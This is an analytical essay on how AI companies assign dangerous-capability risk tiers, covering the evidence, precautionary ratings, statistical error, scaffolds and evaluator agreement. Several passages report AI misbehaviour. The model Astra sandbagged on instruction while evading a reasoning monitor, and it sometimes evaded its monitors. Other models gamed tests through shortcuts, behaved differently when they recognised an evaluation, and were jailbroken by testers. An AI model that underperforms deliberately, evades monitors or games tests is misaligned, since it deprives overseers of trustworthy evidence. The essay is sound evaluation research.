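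SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra separately and found that it had not improved on every test. Astra scored 57.8% on one virology test, the highest SecureBio had seen on that test, but it scored 61.6% on another biology benchmark, where Sol scored 67.6%.

OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement. In the most realistic test, the model had to diagnose 41 problems from OpenAI's own research that had taken experienced staff hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05%, the equivalent of 32 problems, below OpenAI's mark for High. It also beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI cautioned that this did not show that Astra could design and run the largest training projects.

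The High threshold in this domain concerns a model's effect on researchers, and a benchmark of separate tasks provides only indirect evidence of the size of that effect. Comparing how much researchers achieve with and without Astra would provide more direct evidence.

Both of these lower ratings also assume that Astra tried its best. OpenAI checked whether it could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that Astra held back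 in the real tests, because here it was following instructions. The Critical cyber rating doesn't depend on Astra having tried its best, because a model can't produce a working attack by trying less hard.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests on each new frontier model before its first external release, to see how close it is to a Critical Capability Level. Under Google's current rules, a later version needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and the change could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

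Google uses the results to judge whether a model has reached the alert threshold, and may also consider expert opinion and other information. Reaching the threshold does not change the model's level. Google first examines how close the model is to the Critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and then decides on a response, usually adding safeguards. If the model is still far from the Critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may instead change the alert threshold.

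Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro in February as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. According to ConductAtlas' summary of that document, also titled *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model had reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity but not the Critical level, and Google kept its safeguards active. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that an earlier model had also passed a cyber alert threshold without reaching the Critical level.

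Letting Google move the threshold makes sense, because an alert that every new model triggers gives no useful warning. But it also lets Google respond to an unwelcome result by changing the threshold. Deciding whether a model that triggers an alert has reached the Critical level also takes judgement, and Google admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Google can use more direct evidence for automated research. It may look at how much its models have accelerated its own work, because it does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into using them for AI research than it does. It cannot do the same for weapons or cyberattacks, where an attacker might work much harder than the company's testers to draw out a dangerous ability.

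### Why OpenAI could release a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical. It could do this because the tier describes what Astra can do, while the release decision depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI's staff set out the evidence on that risk in a separate Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group then considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, taking into account the risk that other companies' models already pose.

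Access restrictions can greatly reduce what the public can get from a model without changing its tier. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack when its standard safeguards were on. With the access given to vetted defenders in the company's Daybreak Blue programme, it completed 92%. The tier is the same in both cases because the underlying model has the same abilities.

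OpenAI also tested whether attackers could get round the safeguards. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and added protections against them. Four outside firms, which had more information about the safeguards than an ordinary user would, then looked for jailbreaks that would unlock seriously harmful help. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

OpenAI also had to consider harm that Astra might cause without a malicious user. In one test, models faced very hard hacking tasks and had the chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead. Before the release, OpenAI reported that Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and that Astra never did. But when OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, and OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

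OpenAI published neither an estimate of the residual risk nor a limit on how much was acceptable, so the decision to release Astra was as much a matter of judgement as the rating. It also relied on weaker evidence than the rating did. OpenAI could rate Astra Critical because the model had carried out attacks that experts could check. To release it, OpenAI had to infer from failed attempts to defeat the safeguards that more determined attackers would also fail.

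## What does a tier mean when it is assigned because it could not be ruled out?

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its experts had already watched the model build working attacks. Companies have moved several other models to higher tiers on weaker evidence. They had not shown that these models had passed a threshold but could not rule it out, so they applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

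### Upgrades without proof

Anthropic assigned a tier this way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards. Its policy required those safeguards for any model past a weapons threshold much like the first one in today's policy. According to Anthropic's announcement, the policy also required them for any model the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

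The evidence was suggestive. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, also new, improved less and did not come close to the threshold.

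Before it had these results, Anthropic had already decided to protect its next top model under ASL-3, even if it had not yet established that the model needed it. It made that decision after launching 3.7 Sonnet, partly to get practice with the new measures. It also reserved the right to go back to the ordinary safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology, while acknowledging in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and each new one was slightly better. The company reasoned that a model could cross the threshold through a series of small improvements, none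 of which looked decisive.

The test results were mixed. On questions about correcting laboratory protocols, the agent beat OpenAI's earlier models but scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. SecureBio also gave it ten hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. It got four right, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap probably overstates the agent's general advantage.

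OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that rarely refused. They rated its success on their tasks at an average of about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. But it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months, and the experts thought beginners would still need practical skills and judgement. The threshold concerns novices, so their assessment was weaker evidence for High than the average rating suggests. OpenAI used the same "definitive evidence" wording the following month for GPT-5.

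In February 2026 OpenAI applied similar reasoning to cybersecurity. It had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering useful flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It had a benchmark for each skill. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes excelling on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first to pass all three, so OpenAI treated it as High although it could not be certain the model belonged there. It had rated the model's predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High.

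| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex (below High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (treated as High) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Attacks on simulated networks (solved at least once in 16 attempts) | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular's network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular's tests of finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular's tests of evading defences | 52% | 53% |

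GPT-5.3-Codex was clearly better than GPT-5.2-Codex at attacking networks, although OpenAI's simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. Elsewhere the two models were close. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. But on the web application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the models were only three percentage points apart, or about one of the 34 challenges. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in Irregular's separate benchmark of long, multi-stage attacks.

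### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity" and gives the example of quick biology tests, which its models now mostly pass. Such tests are much better at ruling out danger than at confirming it.

Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that a model is past a threshold, and they give it a quiz that 99% of models past the threshold would pass. If only 10% of models below the threshold would also pass, a pass would raise the chance to about 71%. But once models have improved so much that 90% of those below the threshold also pass, a pass raises the chance only to about 22%. A failure would still cut the chance to about 2%, but the newest models rarely fail.

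OpenAI's cyber benchmarks had the same limitation. A model that failed any of the three lacked something it needed for High, but one that passed them all might still have lacked something else.

A company can go a long time without being able to rule out a tier. Anthropic described its upgrade of Opus 4 to a higher tier as provisional in May 2025, and nine months later it still considered the biological evidence ambiguous.

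### When staff rule a tier out

Doubt has not always led to a higher tier. In November 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.5 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, and the model had roughly reached them. So Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff who were among the heaviest users of the model for coding. None thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

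Anthropic also gave its own reasons in the *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5. It expected the model to struggle both to stay coherent over several weeks of work and to investigate and collaborate as a junior researcher could. But it thought a model with very good supporting software might not be far from the threshold.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model, and a survey of 16 staff became the main evidence. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five people initially chose a higher one.

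Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question.

METR criticised this evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer in the survey could have meant a 1% chance or a 49% chance. The survey's title and introduction also made clear that Anthropic would use it to decide whether to rule the tier out, and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.

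METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR based this on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. So the rating was probably right, but Anthropic's published evidence was not enough to establish it.

Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already reduced its dependence on them when it released Opus 4.5, by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic published one for Opus 4.6, in which it judged the risk "very low but not negligible".

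At the higher tier, the policy would have required an argument of this kind and ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 4.6 much of the higher tier's treatment while rating it below the threshold. It had given Opus 4 stricter safeguards without deciding whether that model was above or below a threshold. A reader could not have worked out from the safeguards alone what Anthropic believed about either model.

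### How much doubt is enough?

Read literally, "cannot rule out" applies to any chance above zero, however small. Decision theory gives a more useful rule. Let *p* be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold. If the company leaves the safeguards off, its expected loss is *p* times the cost of a missed danger. If it applies them, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. It should apply them when the first number is larger, which happens when

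*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *R*)

where *R* is the cost of a missed danger divided by the cost of a false alarm.

| A missed danger costs | Safeguards should start at |
|---|---|
| The same as a false alarm | 50% |
| 4 times as much | 20% |
| 19 times as much | 5% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |

A company that follows this rule will often apply safeguards to models that don't need them. Among models with exactly a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold, it should expect 19 false alarms for every model that has crossed it. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, those 19 false alarms are together as bad as the one miss would have been.

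The harm counted for a missed danger should include only what the safeguards would have prevented. If the safeguards would stop half of it, the ratio falls from 19 to 9.5 and the starting point rises to about 9.5%. Precaution is therefore a weaker argument for safeguards that do not work well.

Anthropic's survey was too coarse for a rule like this. A cut-off of 50% makes sense only if a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed danger is 19 times as bad, the cut-off drops to 5%, and Anthropic would have needed to know whether its staff put the chance above or below that. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

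The rule can also justify treating two models differently even when their capabilities are equally uncertain, because some safeguards cost much more than others. Anthropic could introduce ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but it thought some of the measures it had outlined for higher tiers might be impossible without help from governments or other companies. This could matter for models like Opus 4.5, which also came close to a more serious weapons threshold, the ability to raise a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one.

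In a trial with experts, Opus 4.5 was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models but still made errors that would have ruined the work. Anthropic rated the model below the threshold, though it admitted that ruling the threshold out was "less clear" than it would have liked. It defended the rating on the evidence, not the cost. Without a published probability and cost ratio, outsiders cannot tell how much doubt Anthropic was willing to accept, or whether it accepted more because the next set of safeguards would have been expensive.

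### Capability mixed with doubt

Under a precautionary rule, a model's tier depends on both what it can do and how uncertain its assessors are. Suppose a company applies High safeguards to any model with at least a 5% chance of being past the High threshold. It puts the chance at 6% for one model and at 99% for another, which has already helped novices through a realistic trial. Both are rated High, although the first is probably below the threshold.

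This makes the label hard to check. If a company treated twenty models as High and each had a 10% chance of being past the threshold, only about two would be past it, and the company would have made no mistake. Later finding that one model was below the threshold would not show that its label was wrong. To judge the labels, someone would need to compare the probabilities behind them with the outcomes over many models.

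The tier can also change without any change to the model. Better tests might clear Opus 4 and return it to the ordinary safeguards, while poor tests could leave a harmless model at High indefinitely. One advantage of this approach is that the company bears the burden of uncertainty. If safeguards started only after proof of danger, a company could avoid them by testing less thoroughly.

Waiting for proof would also leave people exposed. Anthropic found that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold, so a company that waited might release several unprotected models before it had an answer. An OpenAI staff member, quoted by Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks,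 praised the decision as an example of the precaution that new technologies need.

Precautionary safeguards can inconvenience legitimate biologists. When OpenAI tested one of ChatGPT agent's biology monitors on deliberately difficult examples, about 35% of the content it flagged was not dangerous enough to block. That inconvenience is small compared with the harm the threshold describes, and the case for starting safeguards early seems strong.

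The case for using the same word for suspected and proven danger is much weaker, because readers can easily miss the doubt. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Goldman also quoted OpenAI's caveat about the lack of definitive evidence, but someone who saw only Altman's phrase would think OpenAI had established that the model reached that level, when it had only failed to rule that out.

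A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced that model as the company's first general-purpose one with safeguards for High cyber capability, which leaves open whether the model had reached the High threshold. Even attentive readers can struggle with the distinction. One commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had.

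The lost information matters most when a company wants others to act. Anthropic found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. A government has much less reason to impose costly rules on a whole industry when one company can't rule out a danger than when that company has demonstrated it.

### Publishing two findings

Companies could keep the precaution and lose less information by publishing "reached" and "not ruled out" as separate findings. They already make the distinction in their longer documents, so the change would take very little extra work.

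| Model and domain | What the company announced | Separate finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Not ruled out |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | Treated as High | Not ruled out |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | Treated as High | Not ruled out |
| Claude Opus 4.6, entry-level AI research | Below the threshold | Ruled out, mainly on staff judgement |
| Astra, cybersecurity | Critical | Reached |

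The new wording would distinguish Astra's rating from ratings based on uncertainty, but a model with a 6% chance of being past the threshold and one with a 60% chance would both still be "not ruled out". Including a rough probability with the finding would help distinguish them.

The wording would also need a standard for ruling a threshold out. The Opus 4.6 entry in the table illustrates the problem. If a survey whose lowest answer is "less than 50%" is enough, a company can say it has ruled out a threshold even when its staff think there is a substantial chance the model has crossed it. A company could avoid this by stating in advance the highest probability it would accept and the evidence it would need.

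A company might also leave a model at "not ruled out" for years, since the phrase sounds milder than "reached" and nothing requires it to decide. To avoid this, it could name the study that would settle the question and say when the result is due, although Anthropic's experience with its laboratory trial suggests that some studies will finish too late to help. The safeguards would also have to be the same for both findings, because if "not ruled out" came with lighter ones, the company could save money by leaving the question open.

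## Would the same model get the same tier if it were tested again?

A company could run the same tests on the same model twice and reach two different tiers. The chance of this depends on how much error the tests contain and how close the model is to the threshold. It is easiest to calculate when a single score decides the tier.

### Error near a cut-off

Suppose a company puts a model in the higher tier if its score reaches a cut-off. The model's true score is the average it would get over endless repetitions of the test. Single scores scatter around that average in a bell curve, and the standard deviation of the scatter is the standard error. If the true score is *d* standard errors from the cut-off, the chance that one test puts the model on the wrong side is

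*q* = Φ(−*d*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Two independent tests agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

chance of agreement = (1 − *q*)² + *q*²

If a model's true score is half a standard error above the cut-off, the probability *q* that a test places it below the cut-off is Φ(−0.5), or about 0.31. The chance that two independent tests give the same tier is then 0.69² + 0.31², or about 0.57.

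| Distance from the cut-off, in standard errors | One test gives the wrong tier | Two tests agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 57% |
| 1 | 16% | 73% |
| 2 | 2% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 99.7% |

If a model's true score is half a standard error from a tier's threshold, two tests will put it in the same tier about 57% of the time, which is not much better than the 50% expected from chance. Even when the tests agree, both are wrong about one time in six.

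The overall rate of agreement therefore depends on how far the models are from the cut-off. If nine out of ten models are two standard errors away and the tenth is half a standard error away, two rounds of testing should agree about 92% of the time. If nine are half a standard error away and the tenth is two, the figure falls to 61%. A company that reported 92% agreement across all its models would reveal little about how often a model near the cut-off would get the same tier again.

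Real ratings combine several tests with human judgement, so the table doesn't directly show how reliable they are. But judgement doesn't remove the problem, because the people assigning the tier still start from noisy test results.

### Small tests

Many tests of dangerous abilities contain only a few dozen tasks, because each task is expensive to build and run. If a model succeeds on 8 of 20 tasks, its score is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 61%, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. Cut-offs of 30% and 50% would both fall inside that interval.

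| Result | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| 32 of 80 | 40% | 30% to 51% |
| 128 of 320 | 40% | 35% to 45% |

Halving the standard error of a model's score takes four times as many tasks. A company would need 16 times as many to move a model with the same score from half a standard error above the cut-off to two. Astra solved 32 of the 41 research problems in OpenAI's set, or 78%, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 88%.

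These intervals treat the tasks as a random sample of all the tasks that matter. A company that reran the same 20 tasks would usually see less variation. A model might solve the same 8 and fail the other 12 every time, but score very differently on another set of 20. To learn how reliable a rating is, a company has to test the model on different tasks as well as repeat the runs.

Tests that are too easy leave the upper limit of a model's ability uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its set of narrow cyber tests. Those tasks would take a skilled person up to 12 hours. AISI could estimate the models' minimum ability, but its upper estimates were very uncertain because it had no harder tasks to give them.

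### Scaffolds and tools

Testing a model on more tasks reduces the error from the choice of tasks but does much less to reduce the error from the scaffold. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and turns its output into actions.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on the same tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that includes tasks such as searching the web and reading files. One scaffold let the model alternate between reasoning and acting, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a plan before using any tools. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. On a 20-task test, that difference is about two and a half standard errors, enough to move a model from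 well below a cut-off to well above it.

The 28-point figure leaves out runs that a software defect spoiled. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work. This distinction makes little difference to a tier, because an attacker can choose the tools as well as the scaffold.

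Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, which would have made tests of frontier models more reliable. The results did not support this. GPT-5.5's gap on the harder tasks was only 6 points, but Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained more from the structured scaffolds than the other two. Starace also cites a 2025 paper by Pimpale and colleagues, in which an older Claude model scored 33% on a software benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

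Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how much of this uncertainty extra tasks could remove. They used generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory that divides the error by source. In their model, the reliability of a ranking of models is

reliability = *M* ÷ (*M* + *T*/*t* + *S*/*s* + *E*/(*t* × *s*))

Here *M* is the variance of true differences between models, *T* is the variance that arises because particular models suit particular tasks, *S* is the variance that arises because particular models suit particular scaffolds, and *E* is the remaining variance. The test has *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. As *t* grows, the terms with *T* and *E* shrink towards zero, but *S*/*s* stays the same. If *M* and *S* are equal and the company uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, however many tasks it adds. With eight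 scaffolds, the maximum is 0.89.

Hardy and colleagues estimated that the reliability of model rankings on nine public benchmarks ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on the least reliable benchmark, which tests web browsing. Rankings of specific model and scaffold combinations were much more reliable, at 0.935 or above.

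Those benchmarks measure ordinary skills such as programming and customer service, and none had results for more than three scaffolds, so the individual estimates are rough. But tier decisions are probably less reliable than these results suggest. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, and whether a model crosses a threshold depends on its absolute score, not its rank.

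Frameworks also need the model's score with its best scaffold, rather than its average across scaffolds, because a determined attacker would use the best one. But a company that picks its highest result can overestimate that score. Suppose the model's true score is 40% with each of five scaffolds. If the company tries each scaffold on a different set of 20 tasks, the highest of the five results will average about 53% through luck alone. The company can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another.

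### Computing budget

A model's result can also depend on when testers stop the test, which they usually do by limiting the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads and writes as it works. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. If a tier started at eight hours, those models would fall below it at the lower limit and within it at the higher one. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set was 12 hours. More direct evidence comes from a 20-hour simulated attack, which models finished only when they had at least 30 million tokens.

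A low token limit reduces scores most on the hardest tasks because they need the most work. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens, so a fixed limit tends to understate their capabilities more than those of older models.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied the same effect across seven benchmarks. Models had between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark, and in the main experiment could submit up to 999 answers. More tokens helped substantially in cybersecurity, mathematics and some software tasks, but much less in medicine. Telling a model whether each answer was correct also helped, especially where the model could use that feedback to keep searching.

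This kind of feedback is more realistic for some threats than for others. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, but someone trying to grow a virus may wait days or weeks to learn that a step has failed. So a cyber test might understate the danger if it gives no feedback, and instant feedback in a biology test might overstate it.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's performance at a range of token budgets instead of one score. For a tier decision, the most useful part of these results is whether the score is still rising at the largest budget. If it is, the company has found only a lower bound on the model's performance, and a score just below the cut-off is a weak reason to keep the model in the lower tier.

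### Leaked answers and recognised tests

Some errors would recur on every retest, so the results would agree but still be wrong. Contamination, where a model has seen test material during training, can cause such errors, so OpenAI also tested Astra on newer browser flaws.

Models can also raise their scores by finding shortcuts during a test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes models that looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to fix, or reproduced a figure by reading a text file instead of running the analysis. The paper also describes errors that lower scores, such as conflicting instructions from the benchmark and the scaffold. Testers can't detect these problems from a score alone, so they need to read records of what the model did.

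The format of the questions can also change a model's score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a model scored 90% on a test of social bias with multiple-choice options and 99% on the same questions without them. The test measures behaviour, not dangerous ability. But if a company made such a score a condition of release, as xAI did with its honesty benchmark, the choice of format could determine whether a model passed.

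Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether this changes their behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that writing that they were in a test had little effect on how openly available reasoning models behaved in benchmarks. But in experiments from 2025, models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being evaluated. Other researchers found models more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. If the same is true of frontier models, evaluation awareness threatens evidence about safeguards and misalignment more than it threatens ratings for biology or cybersecurity.

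Correcting scores for a model's recognition that it is being tested would be difficult. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several ways of measuring this recognition in 37 open models and found that most of the measures did not track a single trait. An explicit cue that the model was in a test helped weak models and hurt strong ones trained to follow instructions, so no single adjustment would suit both. Retesting would not solve sandbagging, because a model that underperformed undetected, as OpenAI found Astra could when told to, would probably get the same low score again.

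### How exams set a pass mark

Exam boards have long had to turn scores into pass or fail decisions. A common approach is the Angoff method, which the American psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts first agrees on a description of a borderline candidate who only just deserves to pass. Each panellist then estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. If a panellist's estimates for five questions are 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%, they add up to 3, so that panellist's pass mark is 3 out of 5. The board averages these marks, often after the panellists have discussed their differences and seen how real candidates performed.

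The method also shows how uncertain the pass mark is. If ten panellists' marks have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the standard error of their average is 8 ÷ √10, or about 2.5 points, so a different panel could easily have set the pass mark a few points higher or lower.

Exam boards then estimate decision consistency, the share of candidates who would get the same result on two equivalent versions of the exam. They also estimate decision accuracy, the share whose result matches their true standing. These correspond to the two percentages in the table of distances above, averaged over all candidates. Statistical models can estimate both figures from one sitting, so boards rarely make everyone sit the exam twice.

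The frameworks include parts of this process.

| Step | What the frameworks have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the borderline case | Written thresholds | A description of a model that only just meets each one |
| Set the pass mark | OpenAI's marks, some based on human experts' scores or a survey of outside experts | A published estimate, question by question, of how a borderline model would do |
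| Measure the error near the mark | Intervals or repeated runs for some tests | A requirement to report the error at the cut-off |
| Measure decision consistency | Occasional retests | A requirement to estimate how often a model would keep its tier |

OpenAI based its 31% mark for virology on specialists' scores, which illustrates the gap in the second row. An Angoff panel would instead estimate the score of a model barely able to help a novice make a known pathogen. That score could be well above or below 31%.

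Anthropic's first policy had a simpler rule for autonomy. A model counted as showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help if it succeeded on half of a listed set of tasks. The current policy sets no such pass mark, so there is no fixed procedure to repeat.

The safety chapter of the EU's code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), goes a little further. It commits signatories to valid and reproducible evaluations, and to elicitation at least as good as the relevant attackers could manage. It also calls for enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But its appendix on evaluations sets no numerical standard for reproducibility, so a company could satisfy it without finding out how often retesting would change a model's tier.

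Exam methods would not transfer perfectly to AI models. Panellists can draw on years of teaching borderline students, but nobody has seen a model exactly at the Critical threshold, and questions that people find hard may be easy for a model. A company also has too few models for a meaningful average. Unlike an exam board, however, it can test the same model a hundred times with no memory carried over between attempts. For a model near a threshold, a company could repeat the whole assessment with new tasks and fresh elicitation, then publish both results.

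### Safety margins

A company can also allow for error by acting before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy defined this safety margin in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a developer would need to train an equally capable model without any improvements in method. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would trigger a response at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began, and promised to test again each time effective compute grew fourfold.

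Anthropic planned to retest models after each fourfold increase and set the warning level at a sixth of the danger level, which left some margin. If the warning level was 100 units and the danger began at 600, a model at 99 units would face its next test at about 396, still below 600. Anthropic also promised tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

The sixfold margin depended on knowing how dangerous abilities grow with computing power, and Anthropic did not know this well enough. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the risk from both shortfalls minimal.

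A member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team was franker in a comment on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. They said the under-elicitation had been significant, but the models were far enough below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to push them over. This defence is reasonable and follows the same logic as the table of distances. It would be much weaker today because Anthropic's models have come close to several thresholds.

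Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin that month. It explained in its changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer it needed, though it still aspired to have one. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect a model's results. This was more honest than keeping a figure it couldn't justify, but outsiders lost a standard for judging whether the margin was too small.

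The EU code still requires a margin that accounts for under-elicitation, later improvements to the model, the accuracy of similar past assessments and the chance that safeguards will fail. The company chooses the size of the margin, which only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

Sampling error sets a minimum gap between the warning mark and the threshold. Suppose a model exactly at the threshold would have a true score of 60%, and the company wants no more than about a 5% chance of missing it. The warning mark should then be 1.64 standard errors below 60%, which is about 42% on a 20-task test and just over 55% on a 320-task test. The longer test also produces far fewer false alarms. A model with a true score of 50% would trigger the warning about three times in four on the 20-task test, but only about one time in forty on the 320-task test.

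The margin then has to grow to cover errors that adding more tasks does not reduce. If attackers with better scaffolds or larger budgets could add 10 points to a model's score, the warning mark should be about 10 points lower. Companies could estimate that allowance from their past releases by comparing their best score before each release with the best score anyone got from the same model a year later.

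## Would independent evaluators assign the same tier?

When a company repeats its own tests, the same people usually interpret the threshold and weigh the results, with the same incentives to prefer one answer. An outside evaluator may read the threshold differently and has less at stake. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making thresholds specific enough that several evaluators "with access to the same resources" would agree on the result.

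Nobody appears to have published a study in which independent parties assign tiers to the same models under the same framework without seeing each other's answers. The closest evidence comes from outside tests of particular models and outside reviews of ratings that companies had already made. Other industries have measured agreement between evaluators directly, using statistics that would also work for risk tiers.

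### Agreement beyond chance

Imagine that two evaluators, A and B, rate the same 50 cases, where a case is one model in one domain.

| | B: below High | B: High | B: Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: below High** | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| **A: High** | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| **A: Critical** | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Evaluators A and B agree on 40 of the 50 cases (80%). But both rated most cases below High, so they would often have agreed even if they had assigned the same proportions of labels at random. A rated 68% of cases below High and B rated 66%, so both would have chosen that label by chance in about 45% of cases (0.68 × 0.66). Chance agreement on High and Critical brings the total to 52%.

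Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

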